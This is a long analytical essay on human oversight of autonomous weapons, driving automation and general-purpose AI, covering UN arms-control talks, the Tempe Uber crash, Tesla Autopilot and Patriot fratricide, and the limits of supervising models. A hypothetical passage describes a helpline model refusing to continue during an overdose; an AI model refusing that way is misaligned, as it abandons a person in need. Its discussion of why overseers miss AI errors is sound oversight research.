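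A ship's defensive weapon system can be limited to firing at fast objects that approach the ship within a small area, and only while the crew has it switched on. Few civilians are usually nearby, although airliners use the same airspace and accidents with defensive weapons have killed people. The Pentagon exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against urgent or massed attacks from its senior review, provided that they do not select people as targets.

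A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area looking for a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one over a town for 30 minutes to find armoured vehicles. The commander has limited the target type, area and time, but does not know which vehicle the munition will attack or who will be standing next to it. By the end of the flight, the information behind the commander's decision is half an hour old. Speed also matters less, because an operator with a working video link could usually take ten seconds to look.

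Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that one level of control cannot suit all weapons and uses. Requiring a person to approve every target would deprive a ship of much of its defence, while always settling for a chance to veto would give a town too little protection. They therefore vary the form of control but always keep three roles for people: a person must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, someone must be legally answerable, and only moral agents may make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies or property.

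On the ship, the crew can fill these roles by supervising the system and ceasing fire if a radar track looks like an airliner. The captain is responsible for switching the system on, and the object it destroys normally has nobody aboard. Over the town, filling the same roles requires someone to see and choose the target, or at least approve it, before the munition dives. A rule based only on the kind of weapon would miss how the setting changes the supervision needed. The munition might need less against a warship far from land, and the ship's defences might need more in a busy harbour.

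Amoroso and Tamburrini propose making the stricter forms of control the default, because nobody can predict well enough how autonomous weapons will behave. States could relax the default only for exceptions listed in an international agreement. This would prevent each government from exempting its own weapons on its own authority, but even a sensible exception for ships would require international agreement.

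### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what human control means when nobody is operating the machine. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

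The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "system" includes the operators and the organisation as well as the hardware. Suppose the commander's reasons include sparing civilians, and a school bus stops beside the tank. If the munition attacks anyway because its software responds only to the tank's outline, the system has failed to track those reasons. The larger system might succeed if an operator watches the video and can call off the dive. Physical control is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. The ship's defences may track the captain's reasons with nobody touching them, and a person who fires whenever a computer prompts them may add nothing.

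The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and likely effects, and to recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must be able to do both. It is not enough to have an engineer who knows how the munition recognises vehicles but has no reason to feel answerable for a strike years later, and a launching officer who accepts responsibility but has little idea when the software fails.

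The conditions can conflict. A more complex AI model might improve tracking by accounting for more of the relevant facts, but tracing becomes harder if nobody can anticipate the model's errors. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count when the designer, the commander and the military lawyer disagree, and the original account gives no way to measure tracking. The account is more useful for diagnosing a failure of control than for certifying a weapon.

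Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest extending their account to self-driving cars. A driver who is legally responsible for a partly automated car but does not understand the system's limits would raise the same tracing problem as the untrained officer.

### The objection that the phrase is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre raised the main objection to "meaningful human control" early. Without a definition, they wrote, the term "risks being only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. It could also do harm if governments adopted it and believed they had solved the problem. An inspector cannot test a weapon against an undefined phrase, and two governments with very different weapons could both claim to comply.

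The UN talks support this to some extent. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with the laws of war but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government can endorse human control on those terms without changing any of its weapons.

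Roff and Moyes reply that critics focus too much on the word "meaningful". They say it only signals that governments still have to work out which form of control is necessary, and that the four elements offer a starting point. They add that existing law has the same weakness, because if "attack" can expand to cover whatever a new weapon does, promising to obey the law on attacks does not guarantee much human judgment.

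This is a good answer to anyone who thinks existing law is precise enough, but it helps an engineer less, because Roff and Moyes accept that specifying how much predictability or information is "sufficient" may be difficult. The limits on area, duration and number of engagements are much easier to check. For example, an inspector can find out whether a weapon stops after 30 minutes, even if nobody can agree on how well its commander understood the town.

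Pakistan offered another way to make the idea more precise by distinguishing judgment from control at the UN talks in 2025, 한겨레21 reports in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to carry out those judgments by starting, stopping or changing an attack. A commander could have either without the other. For example, a commander who has lost the radio link could realise that a strike has become unlawful but be unable to stop it.

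### The UN talks after the November 2026 conference

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked their expert group to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. More than 70 states supported using its work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

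The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without a human operator intervening. The GGE on LAWS's draft from the previous December, *Rolling text* (2025), had required the components to be "functionally integrated".

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that dropping those words could make the definition much wider. Under the older wording, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery was clearly not part of the weapon if the battery could fire without it. In a modern network, different sensors and computers may help find a target on different occasions. Under the new wording, each might count as a component because it can contribute, and might then need a legal review as part of a weapon.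 The group's chair said that the new wording means the same as the old.

The group also weakened the provisions on control. 한겨레21 compared the final report with the June draft and found that these provisions had disappeared:

- a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require;
- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work;
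- a rule against substantially changing a weapon's targets or mission while it operates unless a person makes or approves the change;
- a limit on the number of engagements that a weapon may carry out autonomously.

The ICRC had urged states to keep the first two. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, although a representative of the University of Nottingham supplied definitions the next day. Türkiye considered absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. On the ban, Israel argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require foreseeing a weapon's effects in order to use it lawfully. The United States thought the ban duplicated another provision. Austria answered that the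 text had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

The report kept some requirements in a weaker form. The chair told the preparatory meeting that it still calls for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and that it includes measures on responsibility and accountability. The wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", an order Portugal and Pakistan had opposed because "control" without "human" before it could include control by a machine. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

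The report then went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any party can block them.

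*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks from the perspective of an advocacy group that favours a treaty. At around two in the morning, the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions, and by half past three both were gone. The remaining mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding or whether it will limit targets, area or time. For now, each state decides how much human control its weapons need, subject to the existing laws of war.

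## How well people supervise vehicles and weapons

Many rules for vehicles and weapons rely on a person to notice that something is wrong and act in time. Psychologists and accident investigators have found that people do this fairly well when the machine signals that it needs help, but much worse when they have to watch a machine that rarely fails.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

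At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 715 metres in 19.79 seconds. But the slowest group had a 60-second countdown, and drivers given more time generally use it, for instance to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A long takeover time can therefore reflect a lack of urgency more than an inability to respond faster.

Takeover time depended heavily on the conditions. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. They were also about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although only a few experiments tested this directly.

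These averages are limited evidence that drivers can take over safely. Crashes tend to come from the slowest responses, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Most gave drivers a takeover request, which a system won't issue for a hazard it hasn't detected. A driver can also take over quickly but badly, by swerving or braking too hard. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results cannot establish a safe notice period for everyone, although ten seconds was judged adequate in an earlier review.

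### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

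The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take control. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not just soften it.

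The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin an effective response. Someone who waited for the system to recognise the emergency would have had at most 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data, so the operator could be useful only if she watched the road independently.

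The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. The recording of the final trip shows that she spent nearly a third of it looking down towards her phone.

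### Tesla's Autopilot

One distracted employee might be an exception. The investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 driver assistance system, covered many more drivers. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the regulator reports that it reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mainly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. Of the remaining 467:

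- in 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity;
- in 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions;
- in 111, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off automatic steering.

NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. According to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where analysts could measure this, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

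These percentages cover only drivers who crashed and leave out those who braked in time, so they don't show what share of all Autopilot users were inattentive. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla's data came mostly from crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off.

When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Tesla's Autopilot resisted and then switched automatic steering off, while other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed their assistance. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a design that encouraged them to rely on the system, and that the name "Autopilot" suggested the driver was not in control. This is good evidence that designers can make supervision harder, although NHTSA did not show how many crashes each of these differences caused.

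In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its vehicles with Autopilot, about two million in the United States, to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and opened another into whether the remedy worked.

In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on inattentive drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). An investigation does not establish that the system was driving at the time. In July, for example, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, *NTSB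 investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

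The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited before firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

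The British inquiry attributed the deaths to problems with the classification criteria and equipment as well as misplaced trust. The criteria covered radar-homing missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's electronic identification had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for another form of identification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited view of the surrounding airspace. Even a more sceptical battery crew would have had little information with which to challenge the software.

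Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18 instead.

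The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. Trusting the alarms can therefore be dangerous even when the error rate is very low, if almost everything in the sky is friendly.

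The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine incoming missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Slower checks would have risked letting a missile through.

### Why supervisors miss failures

People find it hard to stay vigilant when almost nothing happens. After the Patriot incidents, a general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people monitoring automated systems to stay highly vigilant for long periods. They must also work out what is happening before they can intervene, which takes up some of the little time they have to act.

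People check a machine less once they have found it reliable. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for when people stop monitoring closely, and "automation bias" for when they accept the machine's output without enough checking. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so supervision can get worse as a machine becomes more reliable.

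If supervisors relax as a system becomes more reliable, they can cancel out the technical improvement. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of such errors, leaving one uncaught error every 10,000 hours. Engineers then reduce the errors to one every 5,000 hours, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half. There is still one uncaught error every 10,000 hours, so testing the machine alone can be misleading.

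People also lose skills they don't use. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Automation makes this worse because the machine handles routine cases and leaves people the unusual ones, which they have practiced least.

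Finally, some decisions leave too little time even for an alert expert. More practice could help a crew use one minute well, but a person warned 1.2 seconds before a collision will usually react too late.

### Oversight as false reassurance

In a 2021 draft of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm when people are unable to provide it. He surveyed 40 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without correcting them.

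For example, a city might defend an unreliable tool for assessing benefit claims by pointing out that an official makes every final decision. If the official usually follows the tool, this review changes few outcomes, but it lets the city and the vendor blame the official for mistakes. Green would instead have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

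Green's survey covers government decisions, where an official may have days to examine a case, so it is not direct evidence about drivers or missile crews. But his argument fits the Tempe crash quite well. Uber could cite the trained operator in the driver's seat, which made a system that could not anticipate pedestrians outside crosswalks seem acceptable on public roads.

Lawmakers still rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that it is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy. Green's argument does not imply that lawmakers should remove the reviewers. An ineffective reviewer may still catch some errors, and removing one without fixing the algorithm could make matters worse.

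### Different jobs for a human in the loop

Whether a person supervises effectively depends partly on their role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles, which the table illustrates mostly with examples from vehicles and weapons.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias or unusual circumstances | A Patriot operator who recognises a friendly aircraft |
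| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | The user of a level 3 driving feature |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An officer who explains why a target was lawful |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of people affected by the decision | A commander who personally decides on a lethal attack |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | An official who approves a weapon |
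| Stand-in | Show that someone has addressed concerns about automation | A safety driver whose presence reassures the public |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A commander who takes a second look before launch |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | An attendant who stays on an automated train |
| Interface | Help people use or deal with the system | A remote assistant who talks to passengers |

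A person needs independent information and enough time to correct errors, but can bear responsibility without either. Carelessly giving someone both roles is unfair to them and does little for safety. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 incident because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that failures are often outside the human's control, and warns against "scapegoating" in law.

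Crootof and colleagues also criticise the habit of dividing work by what people and machines each do better. A person may be better than software at recognising an unusual situation but lose that advantage after hours of passive watching. They therefore want policymakers to regulate the whole system, including the person's training, information and authority, instead of simply adding a person to it.

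### Designing a job that people can do

Many of the supervisors in these cases had jobs that almost nobody could have done well. This is the best reply to Green's pessimism, since employers and designers can change a job more easily than human attention. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, many of which compared takeovers under conditions that differed in one respect. Drivers took over faster when they had practised, when the warning was audible and when their hands were free.

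After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and added training on distraction. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said these measures began to address the problems, but it did not measure how much they improved supervision.

For weapons such as Patriot, Hawley recommends that crews learn from experience to recognise when the system is wrong, practise on difficult cases and stay in the job long enough to become experts. He also wants developers to move away from a rigid process that sets the requirements before anyone has used the system. Air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines show that organisations can perform reliably in complex and unpredictable conditions, but their staff put sustained effort into staying alert to small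 errors.

Patriot's later history shows how difficult such improvements are. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found training inadequate for complex engagements in fiscal 2013. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for. He also noted that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, so these results are not a fair test of how well people could supervise Patriot after thorough preparation.

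People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then responding within seconds, and this weakness appears in too many settings to be one employer's fault. By contrast, the unchecked camera footage, the missing communications equipment and the ambiguous order to make launchers ready were failures of organisation and design. The Autopilot crashes probably involved both, since drivers stopped paying attention and Tesla's checks were too weak to prevent it.

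A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that typical supervisors can detect realistic failures in the time available, including failures that trigger no warning. If they can't, something other than the supervisor has to provide the protection. Uber had disabled the Volvo's standard automatic emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later recreated the crash with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. With the standard braking switched on, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a significantly lower speed.

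## Whether oversight depends on a specified task

The drivers and missile crews who failed as supervisors at least knew what their machines were supposed to do. A driver knows that a car should not hit a truck, and a Patriot crew knows that its missiles should not hit friendly aircraft. Someone who oversees a general-purpose model may have no such standard. This is the basis of the main argument against transferring oversight requirements to these models:

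1. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can recognise an error, act in time and bring about a safer state.
2. What counts as an error, as "in time" and as a safer state depends on a task and its conditions.
3. A general-purpose model has no single task or set of conditions.
4. A duty to oversee the model alone therefore cannot be effective in this sense.

The conclusion concerns only the model, so people may still be able to oversee a particular product built with it.

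### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more exact account of effectiveness in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person achieves this if and only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the person needs | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really reduce the risk | Ofqual's advisers, who could not change how the regulator applied its algorithm |
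| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the right action | The Patriot crew that took a Tornado for a missile |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars in a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, balanced against other people's interests | A racist admissions officer who overrides a system's high rankings of people of colour |

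An overseer needs epistemic access to recognise an error, and causal power and self-control to act in time to make things safer. The argument leaves out the condition about intentions. For example, a recruiter who has to fill posts quickly may see that a screening tool is unfair and still let its ranking stand.

Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have "sufficient" power and knowledge, and deliberately leave the amount open because it varies with context. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need the ability to disregard a tool's recommendations. This makes the definition hard to apply to a model with no stated use, since nobody can judge whether an overseer knows enough without first deciding what they need to know about.

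### Oversight for the sake of responsibility

One objection is that oversight has purposes other than catching errors. Several of the roles Crootof and colleagues identify, such as bearing responsibility or protecting people's dignity, don't require the overseer to correct anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is also mainly about responsibility. For example, a benefits office might have an official sign every decision so that claimants have someone to complain to, even if the official rarely finds a mistake.

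This objection is weaker than it looks because responsibility has its own demanding conditions. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, an official who can neither recognise a bad decision nor change it isn't morally responsible for it, even if they signed it. People's own reactions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants in a drone-crash experiment who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

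The objection works better for legal liability, which Sterz and colleagues caution against equating with moral responsibility. A law could make a developer pay for harm caused by its model even if nobody at the company could have prevented that harm. Such a law might be fair to the victims and encourage more careful development, but it would not help anyone catch the model's errors. The same is true of public legitimacy, since a council can vote on whether to use a model without improving anyone's supervision of it.

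### Errors that depend on the task

Whether an output counts as an error can depend on the task. An invented quotation, for example, is a serious error in a legal brief but may be welcome in a short story. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, accept that an unreliable system can still be under control if its operator values its made-up output for creative work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes the task in its definition of human oversight, which aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system "for a specific task". Its template for planning oversight begins with the task's goals and risks, which are fairly clear in all four of its worked examples (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis).

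*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent on six small programming tasks, each with written requirements. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. The share they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, with about a dozen attempts at each.

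Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that it is more important for an overseer to understand the work than to understand the AI, which is difficult if the work could be anything.

Participants were also bad at knowing when they had missed something. In 79% of the misses for which they rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. A visible failure made them more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These failures were visible only because someone who knew what the code should do had written a check for them.

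Some harms are recognisable whatever the task. If an agent starts to erase a company's only copy of its customer records or send passwords to a stranger, a supervisor should stop it even without knowing its instructions. Sterz and colleagues' conditions refer to risks rather than tasks, and the risk of losing data can be much the same in a payroll office and a hospital. A developer could watch for such actions in every product that uses its model.

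*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a related approach for agents that take many steps. It builds on "conservative agency", the idea that an agent should avoid large side effects, and adds statistical methods with formal guarantees. Such methods usually set their thresholds from past examples, so their guarantees are weaker in settings unlike those examples.

Even irreversible deletion isn't always an error. A company may be legally required to erase a former customer's data permanently, and an agent that does so is doing its job. Deletion is still a good reason to pause and ask. A supervisor can sometimes avoid having to judge whether a deletion was a mistake, for example by keeping erased records recoverable for 30 days, which limits the damage from a mistake and has little downside.

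Some errors don't depend on a task, but these are harms with a recognisable form, and many errors have no such form. For example, a letter that states the wrong deadline for an appeal looks like any other letter, so only someone who knows the correct deadline can catch the mistake.

### Deployments and open roads

A general-purpose model has no single task, but a deployment of it often does. A company that uses a model only to pay its staff can specify what a correct payment is, who checks it and when the model must stop. *READY or Not* (2026) accordingly assesses a specific combination of people and AI instead of certifying an agent in isolation. It reports how reliable the combination is, what it costs to run and how much human work the oversight takes. More ambitiously, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed defining an operating domain for the model itself.

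Self-driving cars might also seem to undermine the argument, because public roads are open-ended. Even within an operational design domain, a car may meet a loose horse, a mattress or a police officer directing traffic by hand, and no manufacturer can list every such case in advance. If oversight required a complete specification, it could not work for self-driving cars either.

The purpose of driving stays the same even when something unexpected happens. The car should still reach its destination without hurting anyone, and a regulator can still ask what a competent and careful human driver would do. For a general-purpose model, the relevant human comparison depends on the use. It might be a careful bookkeeper for a payroll calculation and a careful nurse for a question about symptoms. Vehicle regulation therefore requires much less than a complete specification of the task, but it does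 require a fixed purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

Some deployments also lack a specified task. Each user of a general chat assistant sets a new task, and the company that runs the assistant may learn what the task is only from the conversation. Turning a model into a product therefore helps oversight only if the product narrows what people use the model for.

The argument rules out a duty to catch and correct a model's errors as they happen, wherever people use it, except for the few harms that are recognisable in any setting. Developers could still have a duty to test a model for specific dangers, monitor for those harms and withdraw a faulty version. But withdrawing a model reduces risk only if its users are safer without it.

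### Whether refusing or stopping is safe

A model's closest equivalent to a car's controlled stop is refusing a request or ceasing to work. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight, which Sterz and colleagues quote, mentions a stop button or similar procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". A model can often do this easily, since refusing to write a poem, for example, harms nobody. But an interruption can also do damage, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* advises planners to consider the potential harm from both inaction and incorrect intervention. Two hypothetical cases show how difficult it can be to weigh these harms.

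Suppose a crisis helpline uses a model to answer messages at night. Someone writes that they have taken an overdose, and the model refuses to continue because its developer trained it not to give medical advice. The refusal avoids bad advice but leaves the person alone in an emergency. The model would be safer if it gave the emergency number, called in a human counsellor and continued the conversation until the counsellor joined. Similarly, a level 3 car keeps driving while it waits for its user to take over.

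This fallback depends on having enough counsellors. If two are on duty and each conversation takes 40 minutes, they can handle three an hour. If the model hands over five an hour, six people will be waiting after three hours. The helpline might need to hire more counsellors or let the model handle less urgent conversations itself. Even with better training, the model would still need counsellors to take the conversations it hands over.

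In the second case, an agent is paying 400 employees £2,000 each, and a supervisor stops it after 230 payments, leaving 170 people unpaid. If someone restarts the run from the beginning, the company pays £460,000 twice. Letting the agent finish might be better, unless the supervisor stopped it because a fraudster had changed the bank details.

The company can make stopping safer only if it prepares before the run begins. The agent could draw up all 400 payments and send none until a person releases the batch. Or each payment could carry a unique number so that the bank rejects duplicates. An interruption would then be unlikely to cause double payments, though some employees might still receive their wages late.

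The same model could run both the helpline and the payment run. If its developer found that it was miscalculating tax and withdrew it everywhere, the payroll errors would end but the helpline might stop answering. A model therefore has no safe state of its own, though the designers of a deployment can provide one, for instance by keeping counsellors on call or using a payment system that tolerates interruptions. Stopping a car isn't perfectly safe either, but it ends the danger from the car's motion whatever the purpose of the trip.

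### Teaming instead of supervision

Tsamados and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the difficulty of supervising "foundation models", the large models, trained on vast datasets, that developers adapt to many tasks. They argue that people should control such systems by working with them as a team, and not exclusively by supervising them. In traditional supervision, a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Tsamados and colleagues give five reasons why this suits foundation models badly:

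- the models process information too fast, and in too great a volume, for a person to follow;
- they cannot reliably tell the operator when a task is beyond them;
- their outputs vary so much that the operator may not know what abnormal behaviour would look like;
- it is hard to design a display that shows enough about the system without overwhelming the operator;
- operators who contribute little may lose their sense of control and feel less responsible.

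Supervision is "negative control" in their terms, because the person intervenes only to correct something. Teaming is "positive control", in which the person contributes throughout. Teaming requires a shared understanding of the tasks, roles and limits, two-way communication, commitments that make each member more predictable, and conventions that develop as the team works together.

A bookkeeper and a payroll agent could work this way. They would first agree on which accounts the agent may use. The agent would report unfamiliar bank details and commit to paying only people on an approved list, so any other payment would stand out. After a year, the bookkeeper would know that large bonuses are normal in December. Someone who has helped prepare a payment run is probably more likely to notice a strange payment than someone who sees the run only when asked to approve it.

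Teaming still depends on a task, however. The bookkeeper and the agent need some idea of what they are trying to do to agree on roles and limits, but they can work out the details as they go instead of relying on a designer to specify everything beforehand. Tsamados and colleagues object to the "moral" operational design domain because they doubt that anyone can list all the relevant conditions for a system in a complex environment. They suggest that a team could learn over many deployments which conditions should restrict the system. This is useful for open-ended work, but it requires a person's continuing attention, and a company with thousands of agents could not give each of them a human partner.

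The evidence for teaming is also limited, as Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a review of 76 studies of human-machine teams, most of which used laboratory simulations or games. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Those studies compared performance, not control, but an employer who sees such results may decide to remove the person.

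Part of the 2024 assessment by Tsamados and colleagues is out of date. They thought foundation models would struggle to share an understanding of a task with people because the models lacked reasoning and planning. The agents that Dissanayake and colleagues describe can interpret a goal, plan the work and carry it out. This may make them more capable partners, but it also leaves the person with less to do, which makes it harder to stay involved.

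### Overseers who know less than the system

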